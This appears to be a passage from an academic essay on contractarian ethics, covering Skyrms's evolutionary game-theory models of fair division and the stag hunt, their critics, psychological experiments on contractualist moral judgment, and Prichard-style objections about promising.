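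Binmore says that if Gintis and Seabright were right, he would have to rewrite substantial parts of his theory but would keep its essential message. His general framework can accommodate their view, because the payoffs of the game of life can include a dislike of cheats or a wish to return favours. Their view is a bigger problem for his case for the egalitarian rule, because he derived (8, 4) from the assumption that a person who did badly in the draw would refuse to accept it unless forced to. If enough people would accept a bad draw because they thought the procedure fair, or would punish those who refused, their attitudes would partly replace an outside enforcer, and the argument would support a division closer to Harsanyi's (6, 6).

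## Skyrms on how fair division and cooperation can evolve

Binmore thinks people have a method for determining fair shares, and Sugden doubts that evolution would have given them one. Skyrms's models don't assume such a method, and the people in them never bargain or imagine being someone else. They copy whatever seems to work for others, and Skyrms works out how a population of such people will end up behaving.

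### Dividing a cake

Skyrms, in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996, revised 2014), starts with two people who must divide a chocolate cake to which neither has any special claim. As in Ada and Ben's game with the crates, each demands a share without knowing the other's demand, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than the whole cake. Every exact division is again a Nash equilibrium, so rationality alone doesn't determine what the players should ask for. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999) reports, however, that laboratory subjects who play the game always split equally.

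The simplest version allows three demands, which Skyrms calls modest, fair and greedy. The table gives the payoff to the person making the demand on the left.

| | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest (1/3)** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Fair (1/2)** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Greedy (2/3)** | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose members of a large population meet in random pairs, and let *m*, *f* and *g* be the shares of modest, fair and greedy people. A modest person always gets 1/3. A fair person gets 1/2 unless she meets someone greedy, for an average of (1 − *g*)/2. A greedy person gets 2/3 if she meets someone modest and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2*m*/3.

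Skyrms assumes that the shares change by replicator dynamics, under which above-average strategies spread. If *x* is the share of people using a strategy, *u* is its average payoff and *ū* is the average payoff in the whole population, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*u* − *ū*).

Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads faster the more people already use it and the further its payoff exceeds the average. A strategy that nobody uses stays unused. Biologists devised the equation for organisms that pass their behaviour to their offspring, with payoffs representing numbers of offspring. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, argues that it also makes sense as a model of culture in which people imitate success.

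In a version with separate generations, a strategy's next share is its present share multiplied by *u*/*ū*. In a population that is 30 percent modest, 40 percent fair and 30 percent greedy, modest players average 0.33, fair players 0.35 and greedy players 0.20, and the overall average is 0.30. The next generation is about 33 percent modest, about 47 percent fair and 20 percent greedy. Fair demands then do even better because fewer players are greedy, and the population moves towards equal division.

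### Two stable populations

If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A modest newcomer would get 1/3 and a greedy one nothing, so neither could spread. No other single demand is stable in this way, because greedy newcomers could spread in a modest population and modest newcomers could spread in a greedy one.

But a population can also settle at half modest and half greedy. The greedy then get 2/3 from half their meetings and nothing from the rest, so they average 1/3, the same as the modest. If the greedy became more common, they would meet each other more often and earn less than 1/3, and if they became rarer, they would earn more. Someone who demanded half would get 1/2 from the modest and nothing from the greedy, for an average of only 1/4, so fair demands can't spread when they are rare.

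This mixed population wastes a third of its cake. In a quarter of meetings both people are greedy and get nothing, and in another quarter both are modest and leave a third unclaimed. Everyone would do better if everyone demanded half. Still, the mix is stable and gives each person more on average than they would have with no cake, so stability and mutual advantage over that baseline aren't enough to single out equal division.

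The three strategies also earn the same when half the population is modest, a third greedy and a sixth fair, but this balance is unstable. A small disturbance can send the population towards either stable outcome.

### How often equal division wins

In Skyrms's model, how a population evolves depends on its starting point, so Alexander and Skyrms ran the dynamics from 100,000 random starting points, using a game in which two people divide ten dimes.

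| Where the population settled | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 |

Equal division won in about 62 percent of these runs, and in 57 to 63 percent when people could divide the money more or less finely. Very unequal mixes were rare. These percentages measure the share of possible starting mixes that lead to each outcome. They would be probabilities for real societies only if every starting mix had been equally likely, and nobody knows whether that was so.

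People also experiment and make mistakes, which might move a population out of an unequal mix. The economist Peyton Young proved that if this happens rarely enough, a population will spend almost all its time at equal division in the very long run. But Alexander and Skyrms don't find this explanation satisfying. Suppose a population of 10,000 has settled at demands of 4 and 6, with a third of the people demanding 6. People who demand 5 get more on average than people who demand 4 only when fewer than a fifth of the others demand 6. To reach that point, 1,334 of the people demanding 6 would have to switch to 5 at the same time.

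### Meeting one's own kind

The odds change if people are somewhat more likely to meet others who behave as they do. In Skyrms's model of correlation, a person meets someone of her own type with probability *e*, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

In a population of modest and greedy people, a greedy person now meets a modest one with probability (1 − *e*)*m*, so greedy people get (2/3)(1 − *e*)*m* on average. They do as well as modest people when this equals 1/3, which means that (1 − *e*)*m* = 1/2. Because greedy people now meet each other more often, the two types balance only with a larger share of modest people.

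A few fair people join this population. Each meets another fair person with probability *e* and a modest one with probability (1 − *e*)*m*, which is 1/2. She gets half the cake in either case, so her average payoff is

(1/2)(*e* + 1/2) = *e*/2 + 1/4.

This exceeds the 1/3 that everyone else is getting when *e*/2 > 1/12, or

*e* > 1/6.

Above that level, fair people can invade the mix, and the unstable balance of all three types disappears. Every population that contains some fair people then moves towards equal division.

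Skyrms tested a correlation of *e* = 1/5. The stable mix is then 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, and a rare fair person averages 0.35, while the others average 1/3. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms calculates that fair demands grow in this mix at a rate of 1/60, the difference between those two averages. He shows that with this much correlation, equal division wins from every starting point that includes any fair people. The result holds for any process in which strategies that earn more than average spread and those that earn less decline, so it doesn't depend on the replicator equation.

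Correlation can even sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from the first section and *x* as the share of cooperators, cooperating earns 2(*x* + *e*(1 − *x*)) on average and defecting earns 1 + 2(1 − *e*)*x*. Cooperating therefore earns 2*e* − 1 more than defecting, so cooperation takes over whenever *e* is more than 1/2, however few cooperators there are at first. Binmore relied on the principle that an evolutionary process favouring higher payoffs can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. This holds when people meet at random, but here everyone ends up cooperating even though each could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting against a cooperator. A habit can evolve without being an equilibrium of the game people play when they meet, because having the habit affects whom they meet. Gauthier's argument about visible dispositions is similar.

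### Who would seek out whom

Skyrms needs a reason why people would tend to meet others who make the same demands as they do. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, argue that he hasn't given a good one. Skyrms had mentioned that animals which stay near their birthplace tend to mate with others like themselves. But he offers no evidence that people inherit their demands through their genes, and he wants his explanation to cover culture as well. If children learned their demands from their parents and then dealt mostly with people raised nearby, the demands of people who meet would be somewhat correlated. They might not be if people chose their own strategies, because someone surrounded by modest people does best by becoming greedy.

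D'Arms and colleagues also look at what each type would gain by choosing its partners. Fair people want to meet each other. Modest people get 1/3 from anyone, so they have no reason to care whom they meet. Greedy people want to avoid each other because they would get nothing, but Skyrms's correlation makes them meet more often than they would by chance.

When only the fair seek each other out, with *e* = 0.2, simulated populations again sometimes settle at the mix of greedy and modest. The calculation above changes because the greedy no longer have extra meetings with each other, so the mix returns to half and half. When fair people are rare, each then averages (1 + *e*)/4, which exceeds the 1/3 that the greedy and modest average only if *e* is more than 1/3. At 0.2 the fair average 0.30, so they become rarer.

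If greedy people are equally good at avoiding each other, they do better and rise to 5/8 of the mix. The fair newcomer then gets 1/4, the same as she would have got with no correlation. D'Arms and colleagues estimated that the set of starting points leading to the greedy–modest mix was about 67 percent larger than when only the fair were choosy. Adding a penalty for looking for partners, which the modest don't incur, enlarged that set by roughly another 13 percent.

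Skyrms agrees that arbitrary changes to who meets whom can alter the result, and that the explanation is incomplete without independent arguments for positive correlation. But he proves that small changes to his correlated model don't change its overall behaviour. He also tentatively suggests that if people found it easier to choose partners in the way his critics describe, the greedy–modest mix would become unstable again. D'Arms and colleagues had found the opposite when they increased both kinds of choosiness together. The calculation for low levels of choosiness suggests that fair people have to be much better at finding each other than greedy people are at avoiding each other. Gauthier had the same problem with cooperators and pretenders, and in neither case has anyone measured the two groups' relative abilities.

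Another objection is that people rarely face a choice quite like this one, in which a referee takes the cake away if their demands add up to more than the whole. D'Arms and colleagues grant that food might spoil while people argue, or that a fight might cost more than the prize is worth, but they point out that such disputes usually arise between acquaintances, who know something about each other and can choose whom to deal with. Skyrms argues that the bargaining game matters at least as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract. He seems right that people who cooperate nearly always have something to divide, though this doesn't show that they divide it by each making a demand without knowing the other's.

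### Bargaining with neighbours

Correlation can also arise without anyone looking for it. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 simulated people on a square grid and had each divide ten dimes with each of their eight neighbours. After every round, each person copied her most successful neighbour if that neighbour had won more than she had.

Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs. In the only runs where it failed, fewer than seventeen of the 10,000 people initially demanded half. Equal division took about sixteen generations on average to take over, while the replicator dynamics took about forty-six to settle.

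Alexander and Skyrms varied the neighbourhoods and the copying rule separately to see which was responsible for this, and found that the neighbourhoods made almost all the difference. With fixed neighbours, equal division won 9,972 times out of 10,000 under one copying rule and 9,973 under another. When each person got new random "neighbours" every generation, it won 6,833 and 6,964 times.

Equal division spreads at the border between a group in which everyone demands 5 and a group in which some people demand 4 and others 6. A person at the border demanding 6 does best when all five neighbours on his own side demand 4. He then wins 30 from them and nothing from the three across the border. The neighbour directly facing him wins at least 25 from her own side and 10 from his two neighbours at the border, who demand 4, so she gets at least 35. He sees that she is doing better and copies her.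 The neighbour behind her meets only people demanding 5 and wins 40, so she keeps demanding 5, and the border moves forward.

This is a better reply to D'Arms and colleagues than just assuming correlation, because similar people meet by living and learning in the same place. Alexander also answered them with a spatial model, in which equal division again evolves more reliably. But D'Arms and colleagues expect greedy people to move away or look for modest partners elsewhere, and the grid prevents this. The model is more convincing for a village where people deal with whoever lives next door than for a large market where they can choose their partners.

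### Getting a stag hunt started

People have to produce something before they can divide it. Skyrms (2013), in *Natural Social Contracts*, treats production and division as separate problems and uses the Stag Hunt to model production.

Let *x* now be the share of stag hunters in a population that meets at random. As in Adam's calculation in the first section, stag hunters average 4*x* and hare hunters 2 + *x*, so the replicator equation becomes

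d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 2).

Stag hunting therefore spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already hunt stag. Below that level it dies out, although everyone would be better off if it spread.

Occasional mistakes make cooperation even less likely. In a small group, accidental changes in behaviour can carry the group past the threshold in either direction. In a group of thirty, about twenty hare hunters would have to switch at once to start stag hunting, but only about ten stag hunters would have to switch to end it. If accidents are rare, the group therefore spends almost all its time hunting hares. Skyrms calls this a model of the "devolution of the social contract" and remarks that social contracts do sometimes break down.

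In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), Skyrms studies what could get a population over the threshold. He considers where people live, how they signal to each other, and whom they choose to meet.

Living near one another can help either kind of hunter, depending on how people learn. Suppose stag hunters and hare hunters live on opposite sides of a straight border on the grid. A stag hunter at the border has five stag-hunting neighbours and wins 20. A hare hunter at the border wins 9 from three stag hunters and 10 from five hare hunters, for a total of 19. If people copy their most successful neighbour, the hare hunter switches to stag, and cooperation spreads across the border. A three-by-three block of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters would start to grow in the same way.

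However, this works by a margin of one point, and only if people copy successful neighbours. Suppose each person instead chooses the best reply to what her neighbours have just done. Hunting stag has the higher payoff only when more than two thirds of them hunt stag, so a stag hunter on the border, with five stag hunters among her eight neighbours, switches to hare, and hare hunting spreads. Imitation leaves everyone better off here, even though it seems less intelligent than working out the best reply.

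Signals can help even though Eve can't reassure Adam by telling him she will cooperate. Suppose everyone hunts hares, and a few newcomers begin to wave. They hunt stag with anyone who waves back and hunt hares with everyone else. They get 2 when they meet a hare hunter, just as the hare hunters do, but 4 when they meet each other, so they spread. Waving had no meaning at first and gained one only because the people who waved behaved alike.

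This works only if the hare hunters don't already wave. If half of them wave out of habit, the newcomers will hunt stag alone half the time and average 1, which is less than the 2 they would get by always hunting hare. Skyrms found that costless signals enlarge the range of starting points from which a population comes to hunt stag. Signals can do this even if they carry no information at the end, when everyone hunts stag whether or not anyone waves.

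Choosing partners has a stronger effect. If people meet their own kind with probability *e*, the share of stag hunters needed falls to (2 − 4*e*)/(3(1 − *e*)). This share is one half when *e* is 0.2 and zero once *e* reaches 1/2. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle modeled people who visit one another and return more often to those with whom they did well. Stag hunters gain nothing from visiting hare hunters and soon learn to visit each other.

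If people can change their strategies as well as their partners, the result depends on which they change faster. Stag hunters who find each other quickly prosper, and others copy them. If they find each other slowly, they may give up hunting stag before they have formed a group. D'Arms and colleagues' question about motives applies here too. With the payoffs used above, a hare hunter gets 3 from meeting a stag hunter and only 2 from meeting another hare hunter, so he has a reason to seek out stag hunters. They want to avoid him, so they need some way to turn him down.

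Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, uses an evolutionary account to repair Gauthier's theory. He objects that Gauthier doesn't explain how people come to adopt the disposition of constrained maximization. He answers that repeated dealings create conventions, which support cooperation and help people know what to expect from each other. This is a plausible account of how cooperation lasts, but it explains less well how cooperation starts. Gauthier's choice between dispositions has the structure of a Stag Hunt, and people can't use a convention to predict each other's behavior until enough of them follow it.

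Production and division also affect each other. If a stag is worth 8 and the hunters divide it by greedy and modest demands, each gets an average of 8/3, or about 2.7. A hunter who left to catch a hare while the others still hunted stag would get 3. With these numbers, this wasteful division would end the stag hunt, while equal division would not. So the need to keep people cooperating can favour fairer terms, but only when they have a good enough alternative to cooperating.

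### What Skyrms claims about morality

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, Skyrms describes his aims as "explanatory rather than normative". He distinguishes explanations of how something could have evolved from explanations of why it had to. His explanation of equal division falls between the two, because equal division can evolve from many starting points without correlation, and from nearly all of them with enough correlation of the right kind. Skyrms calls this "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation of the origin of our concept of justice". In his reply to D'Arms and colleagues, he says he chose those words carefully and meant the claim to be modest.

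Skyrms made a stronger claim about language. In the first edition he called the emergence of meaningful signals "a moral certainty", because in his simplest models almost every population ended up with a working system of signals. In the second edition he said that such signals are guaranteed to emerge only in some circumstances.

The second edition also takes account of evidence that fairness norms vary. In ultimatum bargaining, one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Anthropologists who ran such experiments in small societies found large differences between the societies. Skyrms links these to differences in how people see the situation and which of their social norms they apply to it. The variation is compatible with his explanation of equal division, which is limited to a game in which nobody has a special claim and people can't adjust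 their demands to the kind of person they meet. When people can adjust their demands, unequal conventions can evolve between visibly different groups.

In the simple game, Alexander and Skyrms call equal division fair because it satisfies two principles they state before running any simulations. A just division should not change if two people in identical positions swap places, and no alternative should make everyone better off. The models show how people might come to divide things equally, but they don't show that equal division is fair because it evolved. D'Arms and colleagues also doubt whether a tendency to demand half amounts to a concept of justice at all.

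If morality were whatever stable and mutually beneficial arrangement a population reaches, the greedy–modest mix would be just in any population where it prevailed. Alexander and Skyrms call such mixtures "pitfalls along the evolutionary road to justice", which makes sense only if justice requires more than a stable arrangement.

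## What the theories explain about moral judgment and what reasons they give

The agents in one of Skyrms's simulated populations may all come to demand half the cake, but they have no views about what anyone ought to demand. Vampire bats share blood, but as far as anyone knows, they don't think a bat that refuses has done wrong. People do make such judgments, even about dealings between strangers in which they have no stake. So a theory could explain why people divide things equally without explaining much of what they mean when they call a division fair.

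### Following a norm and judging that it binds

Justin D'Arms, who had criticised Skyrms's use of correlation, takes up this problem in a later paper, *When Evolutionary Game Theory Explains Morality, What Does It Explain?* (2000). He complains that evolutionary accounts of morality tend to say very little about what morality is. He finds it plausible that moral judgments concern sanctions, so that to judge an act wrong is, roughly, to think that the person who did it should feel guilty or that others would be right to blame her. Game theorists would then have to explain how people became able to make such judgments, or else defend a different conception of morality that doesn't require this explanation.

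The difference matters most when someone breaks the pattern. If Ada demands two thirds of a cake and Ben demands half, both get nothing, and in Skyrms's model the only further effect is that fewer people copy her. Somebody with a concept of fairness could also think that Ada asked for too much, excuse her if she had misread the scales, and hold herself to the same standard next time. Adding punishment to the model doesn't supply these responses, because a very simple computer program could follow the grim strategy and punish Adam for ever without blaming him.

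Some experiments with small children come closer to what D'Arms asks for. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux 2025) reviews one in which pairs of three-year-olds agreed to play a game that then went wrong, either because the partner seemed to spoil it on purpose, because the partner didn't know how to play, or because the apparatus broke. The children protested more, with remarks like "that's wrong", when the partner seemed to have spoiled the game on purpose. In another, children of three and five agreed to play with a puppet that later left. They were least likely to say that the puppet deserved a scolding if it had asked to go and they had agreed.

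These children distinguish a breach from an accident and understand that the other party can release you from an agreement, which takes more than a habit of cooperating. Le Pargneux warns that the samples in this research are small and the results sometimes mixed. The experiments also concern agreements that the children had actually made, while the theories also require people to judge by agreements that nobody has made.

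### Judging by what the parties would agree to

The psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues asked adults about a stranger who offers someone a sum such as $1 million to paint a neighbour's house blue without the neighbour's permission. Normally only the owner may decide this, but a substantial proportion of participants thought it acceptable to take the money. Their answers depended on whether the offer was large enough to compensate the neighbour. If he would accept a blue house for $20,000, both could gain from an offer of $1 million but not from one of $500.

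These answers are hard to explain as a simple weighing of costs and benefits. Participants were more willing to break the rule when the story described the neighbour as reasonable and likely to agree. They also thought it better to compensate him than to give the money to charity or to someone else who had suffered the same thing. But when Trujillo and colleagues varied the stakes and fitted a model to people's answers, only about a third of participants always imagined the bargain. About a third always applied the rule about property, and about a third switched between the two.

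Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun tested the idea with real prizes. A player could leave another player's lottery ticket alone or destroy it without permission, which made extra tickets available. He could then keep all the extra tickets, split them with the owner, or give extra tickets of higher value to a third player. Most participants judged it morally best to destroy the ticket and split the extra ones with its owner, which the two players would probably have agreed to if they could have talked.

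These results fit contractarianism, but they fit contractualism equally well, since someone who wanted to justify his conduct to the neighbour as an equal would also compensate him. Psychologists in this field mostly call both views "contractualism". To test the views against each other, researchers need cases in which one party is in a stronger position than the other.

Le Pargneux and Cushman wrote twelve such scenarios. In one, two business partners must decide which of them will make a tiresome trip to a client. Suppose the partners are Ada and Ben, and the trip is worth 10 to each of them, less 6 for whoever makes it. If neither would get anything without an agreement, the product of their gains is 4 × 10 = 40 whoever goes, so the Nash bargaining solution doesn't favour either. Now suppose Ada has another client and would get 3 without an agreement. If she goes, she gains only 1 and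 Ben gains 10, for a product of 10. If Ben goes, she gains 7 and he gains 4, for a product of 28. The solution is therefore for Ben to go, because Ada needs the deal less.

Across five experiments and five measures of moral judgment, people thought it more acceptable for the party with more bargaining power to ask the other to do an unpleasant task, or to refuse to do it themselves. This is good evidence that bargaining power affects moral judgment as well as behaviour. But the experiments involved only the small inconveniences of everyday life, and Binmore had always thought that fairness norms worked best in such cases.

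In another study, people judged whether it was acceptable for a man to fish in a lake with a powerful new hook. If only a few people use the hook, nobody suffers, but if enough do, the fish population collapses. Participants considered how many others wanted to use it, whether there was a threshold for collapse, and how everyone would be affected if they all used it. Children aged four to eleven also considered how many people were interested. Both groups seem to have asked what would happen if everybody did the same.

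This last pattern is awkward for a theory based on Nash equilibria. Unless one more hook would make the lake's fish population collapse, a fisherman gains by using it, whatever the others do. A person who condemns him because of what would happen if everyone did the same is looking for a policy that all of them could accept, rather than working out his best reply to what the others are doing. Her reasoning is closer to that of Gauthier's constrained maximizers.

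### Rules and welfare as shortcuts to a bargain

People also make many moral judgments without thinking about agreements. They condemn an act because it breaks a rule, or approve of it because it does more good than harm. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) argue that much of this thinking is a substitute for bargaining. Everyone affected by a decision could negotiate if they had unlimited time and patience. They usually don't, so they rely on these quicker ways of judging instead.

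People can avoid a full negotiation by imagining what the others would say or by following what people agreed to last time. They can also settle a whole class of cases at once. Instead of negotiating over tonight's dishes, for example, two flatmates could agree that whoever has an exam the next day gets extra consideration, which is a judgment about welfare, or that the cook never washes up, which is a rule. If one of them starts a job that keeps them out until midnight, the rule may stop suiting them both, and they renegotiate it. Levine and colleagues think this explains why people revise their moral rules and make exceptions to them. In a later paper, some of these researchers propose using the same approach to guide AI systems.

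Levine and colleagues contrast bargaining with maximizing total benefit. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second would maximize the total at $20, but the first would have no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution gives them five tokens each, for a total of $15, and Levine and colleagues think this probably matches most people's idea of a fair split. They are probably right, but a crude rule of dividing the tokens equally would give the same result, so the example counts against maximizing without giving much support to bargaining.

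In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise a more general version of this difficulty, arguing that other theories can appeal to shortcuts too. If the purpose of morality were to produce the best overall consequences, people with limited time would still rely on rules and rough estimates. People's use of various shortcuts in moral thinking therefore doesn't show what those shortcuts approximate. The house-painting results are stronger evidence because they depend on a particular person's consent.

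### Choosing whom to work with

Adults in the experiments already have a sense of what others would accept. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) try to explain how one part of that sense, the idea that people who contribute more should get more, could have evolved. In Skyrms's model, nobody has contributed to the cake, so equal division looks fair. In Debove and colleagues' simulations, individuals produce what they divide, and some are twice as productive as others.

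Each generation has 500 individuals, who meet in pairs. One decides how to divide what the two will produce. The other knows what share to expect and can accept it or look for someone else. Individuals inherit the shares they offer and the smallest shares they will accept, with occasional mutations, and those who gather more have more offspring. At the start, everyone offers nothing and accepts anything.

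When individuals could find new partners quickly and partnerships lasted a long time, less productive individuals ended up giving 66 percent to more productive partners, more productive individuals gave 33 percent to less productive ones, and equals gave each other half. These shares match their contributions. Two highly productive individuals together make 4 units in a given time and keep 2 each, so neither will accept less than 2 from anyone else. Two less productive individuals make 2 units and keep 1 each. A mixed pair makes 3 units, which is just enough to give each partner what they could have got elsewhere.

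This makes Binmore's formula for fair shares easier to test, because here other people's willingness to cooperate fixes the measure of each person's worth in advance. But the result depends on the assumption that a pair's output is the sum of what its members contribute. If a mixed pair made 4 units because their skills complemented each other, one unit would be left over, and their alternatives of 2 and 1 wouldn't determine who should get it.

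It also depends on individuals being able to leave their partners. When new partners were hard to find, less productive individuals kept most of what the pair made, although they had produced only a third of it. The model also assumes that everyone's reputation is public and accurate, whereas reputations spread by real gossip are not.

Debove and colleagues think natural selection has already produced the result that bargaining would, by giving people a genuine liking for proportional shares. They say this is why fairness doesn't seem to rest on self-interest psychologically, even though it evolved for self-interested reasons. This link between the model and actual moral judgment is plausible, but it isn't part of the simulation, where individuals have numbers for what they will offer and accept but no opinion about whether an offer is unjust. The researchers also acknowledge that the model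 could describe the spread of a custom instead of a gene, and that nobody has the data to decide between the two with certainty.

### Judgments that agreement doesn't explain

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published more than two dozen commentaries on Levine and colleagues' article in 2026. Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral* challenges the article most directly. They described two bargaining situations and asked people whether the outcome that Nash's theory recommends as rational was moral. Over 80 percent called it immoral in one case, and a plurality did in the other.

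Two scenarios can't show how often this happens. But Malter and Metcalfe asked about the outcome, whereas Le Pargneux and Cushman asked who could properly demand or refuse a favour. Someone could easily think that Ada is entitled to refuse a tedious trip because she has another client, but that she would be wrong to use the same advantage to take nearly everything Ben has. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar conclude that judgments about unequal parties can't be explained without standards of fairness beyond strategic self-interest. They also criticise Levine and colleagues for conflating contractarianism with contractualism.

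Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, accept much of the model but think it deals only with fairness, which is one part of morality. People also make moral judgments about purity and loyalty, for instance. Even on fairness, they say, it neglects how much people care about procedures. People who think a decision-maker has treated them fairly often accept outcomes they would otherwise have rejected.

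Mullen and Bauman also point to research finding that real negotiators overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with it. This bias matters a good deal for imaginary agreements, because the other party isn't there to correct it. The man who paints his neighbour's house on the grounds that the neighbour would have said yes is deciding the question in his own favour.

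Fu and Mei, in *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, dispute the claim that people change their moral rules by renegotiating them to everyone's advantage. They argue that moral views changed during the COVID-19 pandemic and that this led to lasting disagreement. They attribute the disagreement to loyalty to social groups, a preference for evidence that supports existing beliefs, and strong emotions.

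A defender could answer that negotiations often fail and that the theory is mainly about small groups. Levine and colleagues do say that they are concerned largely with decisions involving a few people. But if successful changes count as renegotiation and unsuccessful ones count as failed renegotiation, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory. The pandemic seems a fair test, because it gave people new problems and strong reasons to agree about them.

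Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, raise a question similar to D'Arms's. They say people experience moral norms as imposed from outside, and don't feel free to alter or ignore them. The parties to a bargain, by contrast, can change its terms. On this view, Levine and colleagues have no theory of moral thinking at all, because they leave out its most distinctive feature.

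This goes too far. An evolutionary theorist can explain why duties would feel external, as Stanford and Poulin describe. Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues, whose theory Le Pargneux summarises, hold that people do well if others regard them as good partners, and that a sense of duty makes them keep to mutually beneficial terms even when they would like to cheat. A duty that people could cancel whenever it became inconvenient wouldn't make them reliable partners. This explanation leaves open whether the feeling is accurate, which matters once someone claims that moral rules are nothing more than advantageous arrangements.

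### From explaining morality to identifying it

The evidence supports a limited explanatory claim. People often judge by what the parties would agree to, though not everyone does and not in every case, and there are reasonable accounts of why they would have come to judge this way. The identity claim, that morality is nothing more than advantageous arrangements, goes beyond what the evidence supports.

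Its defenders can argue that if mutually advantageous arrangements account for everything people do and feel in the name of morality, there seems to be no need for further moral facts. Similarly, once physicists had shown that an electrical discharge produces the flash, the thunder and the damage, they had no reason to look for some further thing called lightning. Defenders can also draw on John Mackie's argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values would be unlike anything else in the world, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. Binmore calls the book a devastating critique of the idea that morality has an absolute status unconnected with human biology and history.

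The identity claim also makes it easy to see why people care about morality, because caring about arrangements that feed them and keep them safe needs no special explanation. If wrongness were a special kind of fact, someone might recognise it and still reasonably ask what it had to do with her.

A rival theory has to match these advantages or explain why it needn't. But the comparison with lightning works only if mutually advantageous arrangements explain all the familiar features of morality, as electrical discharge does for lightning. An agreement that suits both sides doesn't explain why four fifths of Malter and Metcalfe's participants called one such outcome immoral. The identity theorist could say that they were mistaken or had a better arrangement in mind, but would then have to say which arrangement is the moral one and why.

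He also has to show that bargaining makes moral judgments true, not just that it explains why people make them. Bargaining might explain why people think Ben should make the trip without making it true that he should. Theoretical simplicity gives some support to the claim that bargaining makes such judgments true, but only if people can do without the features of morality that the identification leaves out. Whether they can depends largely on what reasons morality gives them.

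### The wrong kind of reason

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought that philosophers since Plato had been answering the wrong question. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he imagines someone who wonders whether he really ought to keep his engagements and is told that keeping them will be good for him. Prichard says that this answer, even if it is true, will only make him want to keep them and won't show that he ought to.

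Suppose Adam has promised to help Eve move house on Saturday. He would rather stay in bed, but a friend reminds him that he will want Eve's help when he moves next year. That is a reason to go. On Friday, Eve mentions that she is emigrating, so she won't be able to help him. The friend's reason no longer applies, but Adam has still promised, and most people would think he ought to turn up. It therefore looks as if his own advantage was never the reason he ought to go.

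The best defence is to separate the reason for having a practice from the reason for acting within it. Rawls drew this distinction in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), and Hume's account of promising suggests something similar. People have the practice of promising because it benefits them. But when someone taking part in it asks why he should turn up on Saturday, the answer is "because you promised". The answer doesn't appeal to self-interest. Similarly, telling a chess player that chess is enjoyable doesn't explain why she can't move her rook diagonally.

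This deals with part of Prichard's objection. It even suggests that an advantageous practice might work better if the people in it didn't think about their advantage, as Debove and colleagues also suppose. But Adam can still ask why he should act within the practice this time. A bored chess player can quit the game, but Adam isn't supposed to be free to abandon his promise whenever keeping it no longer benefits him.

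### A promise that nobody else knows about

The gap is clearest when cheating carries no risk. A dying man gives Eve £10,000 in cash, and she promises to pass it on to his nephew. Nobody else, including the nephew, knows about the money. Eve isn't troubled by guilt, and she would like a new car.

The folk theorem doesn't help here, because the threat of losing cooperation works only if others might detect the breach. Eve has nothing to fear, however patient she is, so if all her reasons come from her own ends, she has no reason to give up the money.

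Most people would say that Eve ought to hand it over. The identity theorist can agree that a general practice of keeping such promises benefits everyone, but the identity claim covers only arrangements that agents have reason to keep. If Eve has no reason to keep this promise, the theorist must either say that she does nothing wrong by breaking it, which is very hard to believe, or accept that some moral reasons don't come from the agent's advantage.

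Gauthier would say that Eve has a reason to hand over the money, and should do so even though nobody would ever know if she kept it. In his view, the dying man trusted her because he could see well enough what sort of person she was, and she benefits throughout her life from being someone others can trust in this way. He thinks rational compliance with agreed constraints rescues morality from its "foundational crisis" (quoted by Le Pargneux).

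This reply partly answers Prichard. A constrained maximizer doesn't ask on each occasion whether honesty will benefit her, so she can keep her promise because she made it. She considers her own advantage only when deciding what kind of person to be. But Darwall's and MacIntosh's objections apply again here, since a good reason to have become trustworthy isn't obviously a reason to keep a promise after she has already received the benefits.

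Even if those objections fail, Gauthier's reason for keeping promises depends, oddly, on how well a person can deceive others. Suppose Eve is so good an actress that people would trust her whatever she was really like. She would then gain nothing by becoming a constrained maximizer, so Gauthier's argument would no longer give her a reason to hand over the money. Yet the nephew has lost just as much, and the dying man relied on her just as completely. On Gauthier's account, the best liars have the fewest obligations to keep promises, so the account is probably wrong about what creates those obligations.

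Binmore would concede that Eve could dismiss any reason his theory gives her to hand over the cash. He would expect some people in her position to keep it, just as some foragers hoard food. If the critic insists that she ought to hand it over regardless, Binmore can ask where that "ought" gets its authority. He thinks philosophers since Plato have claimed such authority for their principles without being able to show that anything has it. If he is right, their theories don't give Eve a reason she couldn't dismiss either.

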